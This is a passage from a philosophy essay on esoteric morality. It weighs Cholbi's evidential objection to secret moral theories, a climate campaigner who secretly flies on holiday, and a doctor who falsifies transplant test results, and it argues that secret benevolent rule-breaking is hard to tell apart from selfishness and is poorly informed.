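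This shows that Hooker cannot rule out duplicity completely. The philosopher Ben Eggleston argues that the same is true of nearly every moral theory. Nearly all of them allow people to avert disasters, and in some possible disaster the only way to do so would be to stop some people from relying on the theory. A rule that permits secrecy only in disasters is much narrower, though, than one that permits it for any net gain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the difference would be small in practice, partly because Hooker is willing to count a single death as a disaster. But the narrower rule would at least stop officials from lying to make modest improvements.

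In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker replies by pointing out a different problem. If we judge every act by its results, we must judge blame and punishment the same way. It may then be right for the general to spare the deserter and also right for everyone else to condemn and punish the general for it. These judgments don't contradict each other, but knowing that he acted rightly is of little use to the general, because he cannot appeal to it when he explains himself to the court.

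Cholbi thinks most critics of esoteric morality have relied on moral assumptions that its defenders can reject, so he looks for an objection about evidence. Any moral theory burdens some people and benefits others. To know whether these burdens and benefits are justified, we need to know how heavy the burdens are. The people who bear them are usually the best witnesses, because nobody can fully learn from the outside what it is like to bring up a child or lose a home. Their testimony can be mistaken or self-serving, but a theorist who never asks for it ignores essential evidence.

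A defender of secrecy could reply that theorists can ask people about their burdens without telling them the theory. Cholbi admits that this is possible but argues that the parts of a theory depend on each other. If the people consulted find their burdens unacceptable, the theorists might change their view of what is valuable, how much they require of anyone, or other parts of the theory. Since the theorists relied on these people's judgement about the burdens, they have no good reason to ignore it when making the changes. He concludes that nobody can justify a theory without opening all of it to everyone.

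That last step is the weakest. A hospital can learn a lot by asking patients how much they fear an operation, without assuming they are equally good judges of statistics or ethics. But Cholbi's more modest point is a serious problem for anyone who breaks a rule in secret. She usually has to guess how much her act will matter to the people it affects, because she can't ask them without giving herself away.

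Cholbi also answers Eggleston. People could all accept a theory and agree beforehand that some of them should set it aside in an emergency, as a constitution can give a president special powers in a crisis. The theory would remain public even while some people were not using it. This answer works for emergencies that people can foresee and discuss, but it would not help the genius in front of the television cameras.

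### The campaigner's secret holiday

Voiron and Puumala (2025) apply this idea to climate change in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*. They start from the common belief that one person's emissions make no difference to the harm. If that is true, a consequentialist has no objection to a pleasant Sunday drive, although millions of such drives do great damage. Even people who think their emissions do some harm often find it too small to make them change their habits.

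Voiron and Puumala suggest that consequentialists should publicly promote principles they do not believe. For instance, a consequentialist could tell people to cut their emissions whether or not it makes a difference, or praise temperance as though it were valuable in itself. She could also exaggerate how strict a duty is, or keep quiet when someone gives a bad argument for a useful conclusion. Voiron and Puumala reject exaggerating scientific facts, however, because this could damage trust in science. Publishing the strategy need not ruin it, since nobody can tell whether a particular campaigner believes what she says.

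Voiron and Puumala admit that their view has an awkward consequence. A campaigner could tell everyone to fly less and then secretly fly to a distant island for a holiday. If her flight makes no difference to the climate and she enjoys herself, the world is slightly better for it. They grant that this may look hypocritical, and say that such acts are not their main concern. They also warn that if a well-known philosopher were caught doing this, the public might trust experts less.

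This campaigner resembles the treasurer much more than the general does. She professes a stricter standard than she follows, hides her breach to protect her reputation, and gets the holiday herself. She might sincerely believe she is maximising the good, but an entirely selfish campaigner would give the same speeches, book the same flight, and could offer the same justification.

### A doctor who falsifies a record

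The campaigner's holiday does little harm by itself. The comparison between secret benevolence and secret selfishness matters more when a mistake harms someone else. Suppose a doctor has a patient who needs a new liver, and a patient's place on the waiting list depends on test results. The doctor enters false results, and her patient gets a liver that would otherwise have gone to a man in another hospital.

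The doctor may have made the false entry because she believes the woman will gain twelve more years of life from the liver and the man would have gained only eight. Or the woman's family may have paid her. An investigator who found the entry could not tell which. Even if he found no payment, she might have wanted the family's gratitude or a reputation as a doctor whose patients survive. She might not be sure herself, since people sometimes mix the general good with their own, as Sam Bankman-Fried did.

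The two motives can still lead to different choices if the doctor calculates carefully. Suppose a scandal would reduce organ donations, so that patients would lose 1,000 years of life in total. A benevolent doctor expects falsifying the record to add four years of life, so she should do it only if the detection probability is below 4/1,000, or 0.4%. A selfish doctor ignores the other patients. If she values the payment at 4 points and exposure at −100, her break-even probability is 4%. At a detection probability of 1%, only the selfish doctor would falsify the record.

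However, the benevolent doctor's calculation is harder to get right. She has met the woman's children but knows the man only as a number on a list, so she will easily overestimate the difference between them. If each patient would gain ten years from the liver, she achieves nothing by breaking the rule and risks a scandal. The man's own doctors might tell her that he is declining faster than his results suggest, but she cannot ask them, or him, without revealing her plan.

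She will not learn much from the outcome either. A selfish doctor at least knows whether the family paid her. The benevolent doctor can see that her patient is doing well, but she will never find out how long the man would have lived with the same liver. She could falsify twenty records over her career, do more harm than good, and retire believing she had saved many lives. Her good intentions give her no better evidence for premise 6 than the treasurer has, and in this respect her evidence is worse.

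If she thinks the rule is unfair to patients like hers, she could argue publicly for changing it. She could also privately ask a panel of other doctors for an exception. The panel could see both patients' files and would have no special attachment to either. A doctor who had taken a bribe would want to avoid this check, because the panel might look at the real test results.

The panel might refuse even though her patient had the stronger claim. If she then falsified the record, she would be trusting her own judgement over that of people who knew more about the case and had less reason to be biased. She would have a better excuse if the patient were dying that night, with no time to ask anyone. But she could still tell the panel in the morning what she had done and let them decide whether she had been right.
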